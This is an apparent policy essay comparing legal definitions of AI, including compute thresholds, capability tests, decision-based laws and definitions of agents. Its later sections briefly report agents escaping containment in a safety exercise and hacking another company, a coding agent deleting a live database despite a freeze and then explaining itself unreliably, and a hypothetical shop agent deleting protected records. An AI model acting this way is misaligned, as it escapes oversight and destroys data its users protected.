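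A developer could hardly know in advance whether a model would be dangerous, so the order based its interim reporting thresholds on compute, setting them at $10^{26}$ operations for models in general and $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower biological threshold reflects the fact that the same amount of computation can carry different risks depending on the data. The thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

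California kept the higher compute threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The phrase "designed for generality" again makes the definition depend partly on the developer's intention, though a company that used $10^{26}$ operations to train a chat model would struggle to deny that it intended the model to be general.

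New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It does not require generality, so a large enough weather model could qualify. It also covers distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, if the larger model is a frontier model and the distillation costs more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

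### A worked example

For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

$C$ is training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

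Take two models that learn from the same 15 trillion tokens. One has 8 billion parameters and the other 400 billion:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

| Threshold | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicator for a general-purpose model, $10^{23}$ | Above, if it generates language | Above, if it generates language |
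| EU presumption of systemic risk, $10^{25}$ | Below | Above |
| US order's general reporting threshold, $10^{26}$ (revoked) | Below | Below |
| California's SB 53, $10^{26}$ | Below | Below |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, $10^{26}$ and over $100 million | Below | Below |

The larger model would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules for models but to none of the American frontier duties. It would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to pass $10^{26}$ operations.

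The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a developer near a threshold could honestly report $8 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations for a model that took $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. Providers can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached.

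The formula counts the operations used to improve a model's score on its training objective, whatever that objective is. A developer could use $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a model to predict text or to predict the weather. The EU and California therefore need separate wording for generality.

### What compute misses

Heim and Koessler argued for using training compute as a measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute a developer uses and the model's loss, and a lower loss tends to go with greater capability. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong objectives. Developers can also estimate compute, unlike capability, before training starts.

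Heim also co-authored *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that discusses the difficulties at greater length. It points out that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But there are also reasons to raise it, since society may learn to cope with a given capability and a regulator can examine only so many models. The report recommends raising the threshold for the EU's presumption from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models.

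The disagreement over the compute threshold is about its purpose. The threshold can rise with the compute used to train the most advanced models, so that few models are regulated, or it can stay tied to a level of danger and cover more models every year. No single threshold can do both as long as efficiency improves and training runs grow.

Work done after pre-training also makes training compute less reliable as a measure of capability. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of its original training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put roughly a fifth of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, mostly to improve reasoning. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which can greatly improve the answer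 but does not count as training.

Regulators also have to decide which computation to include. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations and learning from it about $10^{11}$, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it includes the computation used to generate private training data. It excludes the computation used to train a reward model, as in RLHF, or the larger model in distillation.

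These faults are tolerable if regulators use compute only to decide which models to examine first. The EU uses it this way, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make compute part of the definition, so a dangerous model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations is not a frontier model under either law. The advantage is that developers can calculate whether a model is covered.

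### Testing capability directly

In 2022 the policy researcher Nicolas Moës proposed defining general-purpose systems by their score on an official European test of generality, though no such test existed. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another report for the Joint Research Centre, describes what one might look like.

They started from a theory of human intelligence, took a list of fourteen abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from it for AI, and chose the four they considered most relevant:

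- *attention and search*, finding relevant information;
- *comprehension and compositional expression*, understanding and expressing ideas;
- *conceptualisation, learning and abstraction*, generalising from examples or instructions;
- *quantitative and logical reasoning*.

Before any testing, an assessor excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. To be tested, a model must therefore be able to follow whatever instruction it is given, which is also what makes B awkward to fit under an objectives clause.

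The tests come from ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions. A language model rates how much of each ability each question requires, using written rubrics that human reviewers have checked. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, the assessor excludes questions that require more than level 3 of any other ability, so that the tested model does not fail a logic problem just because it misread a difficult passage. The tested model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

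An assessor can then average the scores or require a model to pass in a certain number of areas. An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, while geometric and harmonic means penalise unevenness. Burden and colleagues tried all of these on results from fifteen language models. The choice of average hardly mattered, because the models' abilities were fairly even. The pass mark mattered a lot:

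| Model | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

They declined to set a pass mark but wrote that 4.0 seemed to capture the models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and gave GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own table, so it would fail. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, would fail even at 3.0, the lowest mark they seriously considered. That family made European legislators hurry to regulate general-purpose AI. A test that excludes it is probably measuring excellence more than generality, whereas the Act requires only that a model perform its many tasks competently.

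The results are better evidence against relying on compute. Llama 3.1 took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The distilled model started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. It scored higher with roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute because it learned from the outputs of a much stronger model. The scores come from one set of tests, and older Llama models without special training in reasoning may be at a disadvantage. But the gap in compute is so large that the EU's threshold would cover the lower-scoring model and miss the higher-scoring one.

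In 2015 Gary Lea wanted regulators to test whether machines achieved their goals, but an official would first have to choose the goals. Burden and colleagues face the same problem in choosing which abilities to test. They choose four, accept that another selection would be defensible, and leave out planning and social interaction, which matter a good deal for System C, the shop agent. Their choice does have the advantage of being public and the same for every model.

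They also want to express the levels in human terms, so that level 3 would mean a question that one person in a thousand can answer. This is impractical at the higher levels, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would mean testing about 100,000 people. They therefore suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The proportion who can answer also depends on whether the people tested are specialists.

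### Banning what matches a human

Under a bill announced in the US Congress on 3 September 2026, what counts as a crime would depend on how an AI system compares with humans. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described it as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public, but the sponsors released a one-page summary with a definition.

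*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first has capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or is one that someone can easily modify to reach that level. The second could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Developing or deploying either would be illegal, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

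A strong objection to the first alternative, judging by the summary's wording, is that it covers models that already exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known 2014 definition of superintelligence requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The bill uses "match or exceed" instead of "greatly exceeds", and "a broad range" instead of "virtually all". Most people in the field would call a system that merely matches humans across many tasks artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence.

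B can translate, summarise, write code and answer examination questions at least as well as most people. The summary does not specify whether "human" means an ordinary adult, in which case B is already illegal, or the best expert in each field, in which case it probably is not. Adding "can easily be modified" widens the ban further, because better tools or a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring a model within it.

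The sponsors could reasonably reply that they also propose a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which would have little point if the ban already covered everything at the frontier. Their press release also describes the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well adopt the narrower meaning. But developers who risk prison would not want to rely on a press release, and the sponsors could fix much of the problem by specifying the human standard and replacing "match" with "greatly exceed".

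The second alternative, a definition based on what a system can do, is closer to what worries them. In the July incident they cite, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and, as Axios describes it, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. A capability definition applies whether a system is serving its user, its developer or an aim of its own. However, it would be hard to prove that a system meets the definition. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so a prosecutor would have to argue from smaller tests.

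### The objectives clause underneath

Most of these definitions describe a kind of "AI model" or "AI system", and that term often has a definition of its own:

| Definition | What it is built on | Objectives clause in the underlying definition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | "AI model", which the Act does not define | None directly; the definition of an AI system has one |
| US order, 2023 | "AI model", a component that implements AI technology | "human-defined objectives", from the 2020 Act |
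| California's SB 53 | "Artificial intelligence model" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | "Artificial intelligence model", which implements AI technology | "human-defined objectives" |
| Superintelligence bill, sponsors' summary | "Artificial intelligence system", not defined in the summary | Depends on the bill's own definitions |

Only the EU's definition is nearly independent of a definition of AI systems, partly because it leaves "AI model" undefined. A court that had to decide what an "AI model" is might turn to Article 3(1), whose definition of an AI system refers to objectives. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which describe a model by its relation to a system. SB 53 mixes the two terms by defining an AI *model* as an engineered or machine-based *system*, in words that otherwise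 follow the OECD's definition of a system.

In practice, the objectives clause in the underlying definition of AI has almost no effect. A model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train has a training objective, which satisfies California's wording. New York's wording revives the dispute over "a given set of human-defined objectives". On the strict reading, a model without a task chosen in advance could not be a frontier model, and the RAISE Act would miss nearly every model legislators meant it to cover. A court would not readily accept that result. The act is therefore better evidence for the generous reading than the federal statute it copies, because New York's legislators used those words in a law that targets general-purpose models and carries penalties.

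The superintelligence bill could raise the same question if its full text borrows the federal definition from the 2020 Act. Because of the word "can", that definition would probably cover even a system that seeks to disempower humanity, but a drafter who wants to ban machines that escape human control has good reason to avoid a definition that mentions human-defined objectives.

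## Definitions by effects or components, and the case for no definition

Tests of generality and training compute still describe the technology itself. A legislator can instead describe its effects on people, list its components, or leave AI undefined. None of these three approaches requires identifying a system's objectives, but each works poorly for a different group of systems.

### Regulating the decision

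The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that US senators introduced in April 2019, would have regulated "automated decision systems". The bill defined such a system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers" (quoted in the handbook by Adams and colleagues). The process can use machine learning, statistics or any other data processing.

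In February 2022, the sponsors rewrote the definition to cover any system, software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". In the handbook, B Cavello explains that the older wording anthropomorphised software by describing it as making decisions. The new bill excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. It also limited its duties to large companies and to "critical decisions", which affect people's access to things like education, jobs, healthcare, housing and financial services. Congress passed neither version, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2025.

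Critics often complain that broad definitions would cover a spreadsheet. Cavello answers that spreadsheets are very consequential when people use them to make consequential decisions, which is the best argument for defining a system by its effects. The method that British regulators used to set exam grades in 2020 relied on conventional statistics, but it would easily meet the 2022 definition. So would System A, the credit classifier, and both scorecards that Poretschkin describes, because the effect on a rejected applicant is the same whether people or an algorithm chose the variables.

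The definition can be broad because other parts of the bill narrow it. Its breadth becomes a problem when drafters borrow the definition without those parts. According to the handbook's timeline, the approach spread to a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's 2025 budget bill, which Congress removed before passing the bill. A law that blocks other laws could block rules that have little to do with AI if its definition covers spreadsheets.

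California's privacy agency chose a narrower test in rules that it completed in September 2025. California's Civil Code directs the agency to write rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making and to get information about it, but does not define the term. The agency's definition covers technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making with computation, wholly or substantially. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

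- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The rules exclude spreadsheets, calculators and databases, but only if these do not replace human decision-making. The rules therefore cover a bank that refuses loans automatically based on System A's scores, but not one whose staff properly review every score. This encourages banks to give their staff real authority, but also to exaggerate how carefully those staff review the scores. In the handbook, Ben Winters similarly criticizes the 2019 bill, saying that companies could escape it by describing their processes as less automated than they are. His criticism fits California's rules better, because the 2019 bill also covers software that merely "facilitates" a human decision.

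### Whether ChatGPT made an update necessary

In the online version of the handbook, Garcia, Tursman and colleagues describe how legislators changed their definitions of AI to cover generative models after the release of ChatGPT. They write that "no updates were needed" for definitions like the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

System B, the general-purpose chat model, is a good test of that claim because it often writes text without deciding anything:

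| What B writes | 2019 bill | 2022 bill | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A eulogy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A summary of a loan application, which an officer reads before deciding | Covered; it facilitates a decision | Covered; it is a basis for a decision | Not covered if the officer meets the test for human involvement |
| A credit rating that triggers an automatic refusal | Covered | Covered | Covered |

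The claim holds for the second and third rows. B makes no decision when it summarises the application, but the summary could leave out the applicant's best evidence, and both bills would cover this use. The 2022 bill could also apply to B's developer, because it covers large companies that offer tools likely to be used for critical decisions.

The claim fails for most of what was new about ChatGPT. B can invent court cases, imitate a politician or explain how to make a poison even if no one uses its output to decide on a loan or a job. The bills were never meant to address these problems, so their definition still served its original purpose without an update. A legislator who wanted to regulate generated text would need a different law.

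The sponsors' 2022 bill, written before ChatGPT appeared, also added the term "augmented critical decision process", which covers the whole procedure in which a company uses an automated system. Cavello writes that the drafters added it partly to address early uses of generative AI, which researchers already knew well.

The bill does not define "decision", which Cavello sees as a weakness. If a decision is a psychological process, a fully automated refusal might not count, because no person went through one. The bill's definition of a critical decision refers to legal or material effects, so a court would probably treat a decision as an outcome. But Cavello thinks the wording may need to be reconsidered now that AI agents carry out tasks for people.

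### Models and systems as lists of parts

Sun and colleagues shorten the OECD's definition, so that an AI system is a machine-based system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. They say they mostly removed examples, but they also removed "for explicit or implicit objectives". They do not discuss that deletion, and their later argument does not depend on the missing words.

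They call this a conceptual definition, one that explains what something is, and do not recommend it for technical use. For practical use, they offer operational definitions, which identify things by features people can check. A model is identified by its trained parameters and architecture, and a system by its model plus an interface and other parts.

To decide whether something belongs to the model, they ask whether the system needs it to make inferences, whether training changes it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. The weights of a language model pass all three tests, but a user's prompt does not. They also exclude the prompt from the system, because it is data the system processes while running. They treat activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, the same way.

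Treating prompts as inputs removes the difficulty that System B causes for an objectives clause. The request for a eulogy is an input, just like a loan applicant's record in System A, so nobody has to decide whether it gives System B an objective or whether that objective existed before the system ran.

The best reason for a definition to list components is that it helps assign responsibility. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the company behind the underlying model, because it found that parts of the application had elicited the obscene replies. Sun and colleagues contrast this case with Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The regulator objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data for training, but it restricted the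 chat service, even though the data may already have been embedded in the model. An objectives clause would not have helped in either case.

The main weakness is that the definition depends on how engineers currently build AI. Sun and colleagues restrict their operational definitions to neural networks. They acknowledge this makes the definitions less future-proof, and intend the conceptual definition to guide later updates. But they also say a good legal definition should describe what a system does, not how it works, while their operational definition of a model describes how the model works.

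### Decision models, data and interfaces

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that a good definition of AI would refer to the parts of a system that do not change, which they think are its decision model, its data and its interface. They compare this to defining an octopus by its eight limbs and three hearts rather than by its colour and shape, which it can change. Under the headings of model, data and interface, they identify nine issues for regulators, including biased training data, human oversight, and the protection of children and other vulnerable users.

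A decision model, in their sense, combines a forecast with a rule for acting on it. System A forecasts the probability $p$ that an applicant will default. Suppose the bank earns $G$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $L$ on one that the borrower does not. Lending is profitable on average if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the bank earns £500 on a good loan and loses £9,500 on a bad one, it should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 5 per cent. A regulator who looked only at the forecast would miss this threshold, even though it determines who gets a loan. This is a good argument for examining the forecast and the lending rule separately.

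The example also shows that a definition can include an objective without calling it one. Tomić and Štimac say that a decision rule often comes from optimising a loss function, which weighs possible gains against losses from errors. In System A, $G$ and $L$ reflect the bank's aim of making money. In System B, Tomić and Štimac count the rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities as the decision rule. This rule has little to do with what the user wants, so a regulator who examined it would learn little about whether B gives dangerous advice.

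An older program shows how differently the two sets of parts work. Suppose a bank's staff wrote a program in 1990, with no training data, that refuses anyone who has missed two payments in the past year and approves everyone else.

| Definition | System A | The 1990 program |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, operational | Fits the words, because training set its weights; but the definition is meant only for neural networks | Outside; it has no trained parameters |
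| Sun and colleagues, conceptual | Inside | Inside if applying written rules counts as inference |
| Tomić and Štimac | Has all three parts | Has all three parts if written rules count as a decision model |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | Covered | Covered |

Sun and colleagues want their conceptual definition to include older AI that works by explicit rules, but it is unclear whether a program with a single rule qualifies. Under their operational definition, it is clear whether the 1990 program counts as AI, and it would be clear even if the program treated applicants unfairly.

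Tomić and Štimac describe a decision model as the algorithms and rules that make predictions and guide decisions, which seems to include a payroll program. They also say that AI systems rely on "data-driven processes", which might exclude it. Either way, data and an interface do little to separate AI from other software, since a payroll program has both.

They mean their list to complement the EU's definition, so this flaw is not fatal, as it would be if they wanted to replace that definition. Article 3(1) of the AI Act would still determine which systems count as AI, and regulators would use the list to decide what to inspect in them. Their proposal therefore does not resolve their own criticism that Article 3(1) is too broad. They accept that others might choose different parts, such as computing infrastructure.

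### The case for leaving AI undefined

In "When Not to Define AI", the final chapter of the handbook by Garcia and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia argues that discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy all existed before modern AI, so a law can prohibit them directly, whatever technology someone uses. For example, the Advocate General could analyse the copyright dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot without deciding whether Gemini is an AI system.

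Garcia also takes the difficulty of defining AI as evidence that AI is a changing collection of techniques, products and marketing terms. Drafters keep producing definitions that are too narrow or too broad, then rely on other terms, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", to determine who has duties. He suggests that those terms might be enough on their own in some cases. Colorado's experience supports him, since the state replaced its AI act with a law that regulates automated decisions without defining AI.

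His historical examples are less one-sided than he suggests. American telecommunications law was written for calls that travelled over dedicated circuits, which made it hard to classify the internet's packets of data. Early internet copyright law was based on the assumption that central companies could monitor and remove what people shared, which suited large platforms better than peer-to-peer networks. The mistake in the second example was about who would be involved, so defining actors instead of technologies can make a law just as outdated.

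Schuett argued in 2019 that legislators should not use the term AI to set a law's scope. Instead, they should name the main sources of the risk they want to reduce, which could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the surroundings. His proposal works well for System A, because a law can name credit scoring. It is harder to apply to System B, whose applications are open-ended, so legislators would have to name capabilities and find a way to test for them.

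Weitzel found no definition of AI in about a third of the 62 jurisdictions and international bodies he surveyed, while a quarter used definitions broad enough to cover a basic calculator. The first figure only weakly supports Garcia, because the survey included national strategies, which impose no duties and may not need a definition. Weitzel argues that nobody can write rules for a technology without defining it, although he doubts that one definition would suit every field.

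His argument is strongest for duties that apply before any harm occurs. A court can apply a ban on discriminatory lending after a bank has discriminated, and it hardly matters what software the bank used. But if a law requires AI developers to test their models before release, each company has to know in advance whether it is an AI developer. To make that clear, the law has to specify what a "developer" develops.

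Other features of a company cannot fully replace that information. A revenue threshold alone would include supermarkets. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it first has to specify that they are online platforms or search engines. An unreleased model has no users, so a user threshold also could not trigger testing before release.

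Garcia accepts that definitions are often unavoidable and useful. His advice works best for laws about conduct, such as fraud or discrimination. A law that regulates developers can avoid defining all of AI, but it still has to identify which products trigger its duties, for instance by their training compute.

### Scoring the definitions

In *How VADER is your AI?*, Leonardo Bezerra and four colleagues set out a method for judging whether a definition is suitable for regulation. They check it against six requirements. It should:

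- favour no technology or part of the market, and not depend on technology that may become obsolete;
- use unambiguous technical terms;
- avoid subjective ideas such as consciousness;
- exclude work from outside computing;
- exclude software that is not AI;
- include every AI technique.

To test the last three, they compiled examples of AI techniques, other computing, and work from fields such as engineering and statistics. For example, a definition that covers a thermostat or a steam-engine governor fails to exclude work outside computing, and one that covers an ordinary business dashboard fails to exclude other software.

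The outcome depends on which requirements a definition fails, not on a total score. Favouring a technology, or covering things that are not AI, poses a "critical risk". Ambiguity, subjectivity or missing some AI techniques means only "revision needed". A definition has to meet all six requirements to be "appropriate for regulation", and none of the six definitions they examined did:

| Definition | What they found wrong | Outcome |
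|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Covers non-AI software and work outside computing; misses generative AI | Critical risk |
| OECD, 2023 | Covers non-AI software and work outside computing | Critical risk |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2023 version | Covers non-AI software and work outside computing; does not specify AI techniques | Critical risk |
| EU AI Act, with recital 12 | Misses some AI techniques | Revision needed |
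| Lord Holmes's British bill | Covers non-AI software and work outside computing; "cognitive abilities" is subjective | Critical risk |
| Brazil's bill PL 2338 | Covers non-AI software and work outside computing; uses "AI agents" to mean people and organisations | Critical risk |

The method is useful because it makes drafters test their wording against actual examples. But the outcomes depend heavily on judgements that cannot be settled by looking at the examples. The OECD's 2023 definition, for example, covers a steam-engine governor only if spinning weights "infer" how far to open a valve, and many readers would say they do not. The examples of AI also come largely from Russell and Norvig's textbook and a computer science curriculum, so the method partly measures agreement with those sources.

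The Algorithmic Accountability Act shows the largest problem with the scoring. Bezerra and his colleagues acknowledge that it defines automated decision systems, not AI, but still mark it down for covering other software. Its drafters wanted it to cover spreadsheets used for consequential decisions. Whether a definition is over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose, which is not one of the six requirements. It is also hard to see which AI techniques the bill misses, since it covers any system that uses computation as a basis for a decision.

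Their usual remedy is to add a list of techniques that only AI uses. The EU put a list in Annex I of its 2021 draft and later removed it. A list would also be hard to reconcile with their own first requirement, because they warn that new techniques appear every year, so a law tied to particular ones would need constant revision.

They find no fault with the objectives clause in any of the six definitions. They consider both "human-defined objectives" and "explicit or implicit objectives" unambiguous, although Margaret Mitchell found the second phrase unclear. They also recommend the textbook's rational-agent approach as the way to avoid subjective terms. Deleting the clause would probably not change any of their six outcomes, because every fault they found comes from other words.

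## How the definitions handle agents

The objectives clause comes from a textbook account of agents, and in one way it suits System C, the shop agent, better than System B, the chat model, because C works towards a goal over many steps, while B answers and stops. But C also forms goals that nobody gave it and passes them to other software, which makes it harder to say whose objective it serves.

### One run of the shop agent

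C is a language model inside a loop. The model writes text, and ordinary code around it looks for commands in that text, such as an order to change a price. The code carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the job is finished or a limit stops it. Suppose one run goes like this:

1. The shopkeeper types "Raise the shop's sales".
2. C finds that few visitors buy lamps. It gives itself two jobs, rewriting the lamp pages and cutting the price of the blue lamp by 10 per cent.
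3. C orders the advertising agent to write ten advertisements for the blue lamp.
4. While rewriting the pages, C deletes the shop's live order records, which the shopkeeper had told it to leave alone.

The fourth step is plausible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill on agents, cites a press report about a coding agent from the company Replit. In 2025, the agent reportedly deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, even though the user, Jason Lemkin, had put a freeze on all changes.

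| Step | "Human-defined" | "Specific" | "Explicit or implicit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The instruction | Yes, by the shopkeeper | Probably, though it gives no amount or date | Explicit |
| 2. C's own sub-goals | Only if a link back to the shopkeeper is enough | Yes | Implicit in the instruction, though C may write them out in its plan |
| 3. The order to the advertising agent | Only on the same condition | Yes | Explicit, but C wrote it |
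| 4. The deletion | No | No objective that anyone can name with confidence | Implicit if an observer can deduce one, otherwise neither |

The person's objective is the vaguest of the first three, and C's own objectives are the most specific. The British investment rules require a "specific objective", and a court looking for one would find the clearest examples in the steps that no person chose.

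The advertising agent in step 3 may be another company's product, and during this run it gets all its instructions from software. It still meets the 2019 OECD definition, because the word "can" requires only that it be able to serve human-defined objectives, and the shopkeeper could instruct it directly. Walker's "indirect" objectives would probably cover it too.

Step 4 is different because the deletion may not have served any objective. One observer might say that C was clearing out old data to make the pages load faster and so help sales, while another might say that it produced a wrong command. Asking C would not settle which explanation is right. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it replied that it had panicked, but that reply was more generated text, not a record of what caused the command.

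C still meets all three definitions, because they define a system rather than each of its actions, and the shopkeeper's instruction is enough for C to qualify. Whose objective the deletion served matters more to whoever has to pay for the lost records, but the objectives clause doesn't help settle that. Under the "human-defined" wording, the objective behind the deletion belongs to nobody, and the "explicit or implicit" wording allows an objective without specifying whose it is.

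### From answering to acting

C can run on the same model as B, and a company can gradually turn one into the other. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority, describes this process in ChatGPT, which started as a language model alone in November 2022, then added web browsing in March 2023 and a standard way of connecting to other companies' applications in June 2025.

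The objectives clause treats ChatGPT the same way throughout. So do definitions based on generality or training compute, because they describe the model, and giving a model the password to a shop's accounts doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The move from B to C can change the first three while generality stays the same.

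The EU has a partial remedy. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission decides whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. But this designation concerns only a few powerful models and doesn't address what a particular shopkeeper lets an agent do.

Definitions based on a system's effects cover the change only in the areas they list, and Colorado's new law does not list a shop's order records. California already requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, and defines these systems by their "simplified output", such as a score. SB 1106, the bill the committee analysed, would have added agents to the inventory as a separate category, presumably because the existing definition could miss them. Agencies would have had to describe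 the decisions an agent could make or support, but not the accounts it could open or the commands it could run.

A definition by components handles agents best. When a company adds tools and a loop to a system, Sun and colleagues' list of its parts gets longer, so anyone who compares B with C can see the change. Both are AI systems under their definition, so the change has no legal consequence, but a legislator could attach one.

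### What the OECD found in definitions of agents

People use "agent" loosely. *Lost in Definition*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that some firms use the word for software that coordinates tools by itself, while others also apply it to simple rules behind a chatbot. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) argues that several recent tests of AI agents never properly define what they are testing.

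In February 2026 the OECD published a working paper on the problem. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often, then maps them to the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the authors reviewed 18 sources, and a workshop of more than 190 experts discussed the work in November 2025. The results for AI agents were:

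| Element of the OECD's definition | How often definitions of agents mention it |
|---|---|
| Objectives | 18 of 18 sources |
| Outputs, usually actions | 18 of 18 sources |
| Autonomy | In most definitions |
| Influence on the environment; adaptiveness | Often, but not always |
| Inference | Often, though sometimes only by implication |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources |

In the EU AI Act's definition of AI, the inference requirement excludes more software than any other part, while the reference to objectives excludes almost none. Definitions of agents, by contrast, always mention a goal and often leave inference unstated, perhaps because the people who write them assume that an agent is AI.

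The method slightly favours this result because it sorts definitions by the elements of the OECD's existing definition, which has a separate element for objectives but none for tools. The count therefore cannot show whether access to tools would identify agents better than goals do. But input was also on the list and had a low figure, so being listed was not enough for an element to score well.

The OECD drew two descriptions from these sources. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, "using tools as needed to achieve specific goals". Agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents that divide tasks and "pursue complex objectives autonomously over extended periods". By these descriptions, C is an AI agent, and C together with its advertising and customer-service agents is agentic AI. Neither description specifies who sets the goals.

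The paper comes closer to that question when it separates autonomy from agency. PPC Land reports that autonomy means acting without direct human involvement, which a thermostat can do, while agency includes forming goals independently. C's choice to work on lamps is a modest case of agency in this sense. The OECD had already accepted in its earlier memorandum that systems develop sub-objectives, so this develops its position rather than reversing it.

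The paper also distinguishes four levels of autonomy in taking action:

- the system only makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act;
- it proposes an action and waits for approval;
- it acts unless a person stops it;
- it acts without any human involvement.

One agent can be at several of these levels at once. The shopkeeper might let C change prices freely but require approval before it deletes anything. A law that assigned C a single level would not reflect this difference, which is what matters most in step 4.

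### The charge in "Mind the Gap"

In *Mind the Gap*, published in late March 2026, Osmond and Jego argue that lawmakers have misunderstood what an agent is. They compare eleven legal and policy texts with the documentation of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They describe the eleven texts as regulatory instruments and frameworks, but one is an academic working paper and another is a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

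Osmond and Jego find four recurring errors. Texts describe software in terms of human thought, such as judgement. Some assume that agentic AI requires a group of agents, when one model with tools is enough. Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas Osmond and Jego see the real change as the addition of a loop. Some also claim that agents learn from experience, when the model's parameters usually stay fixed and the code only adds stored text to the model's input.

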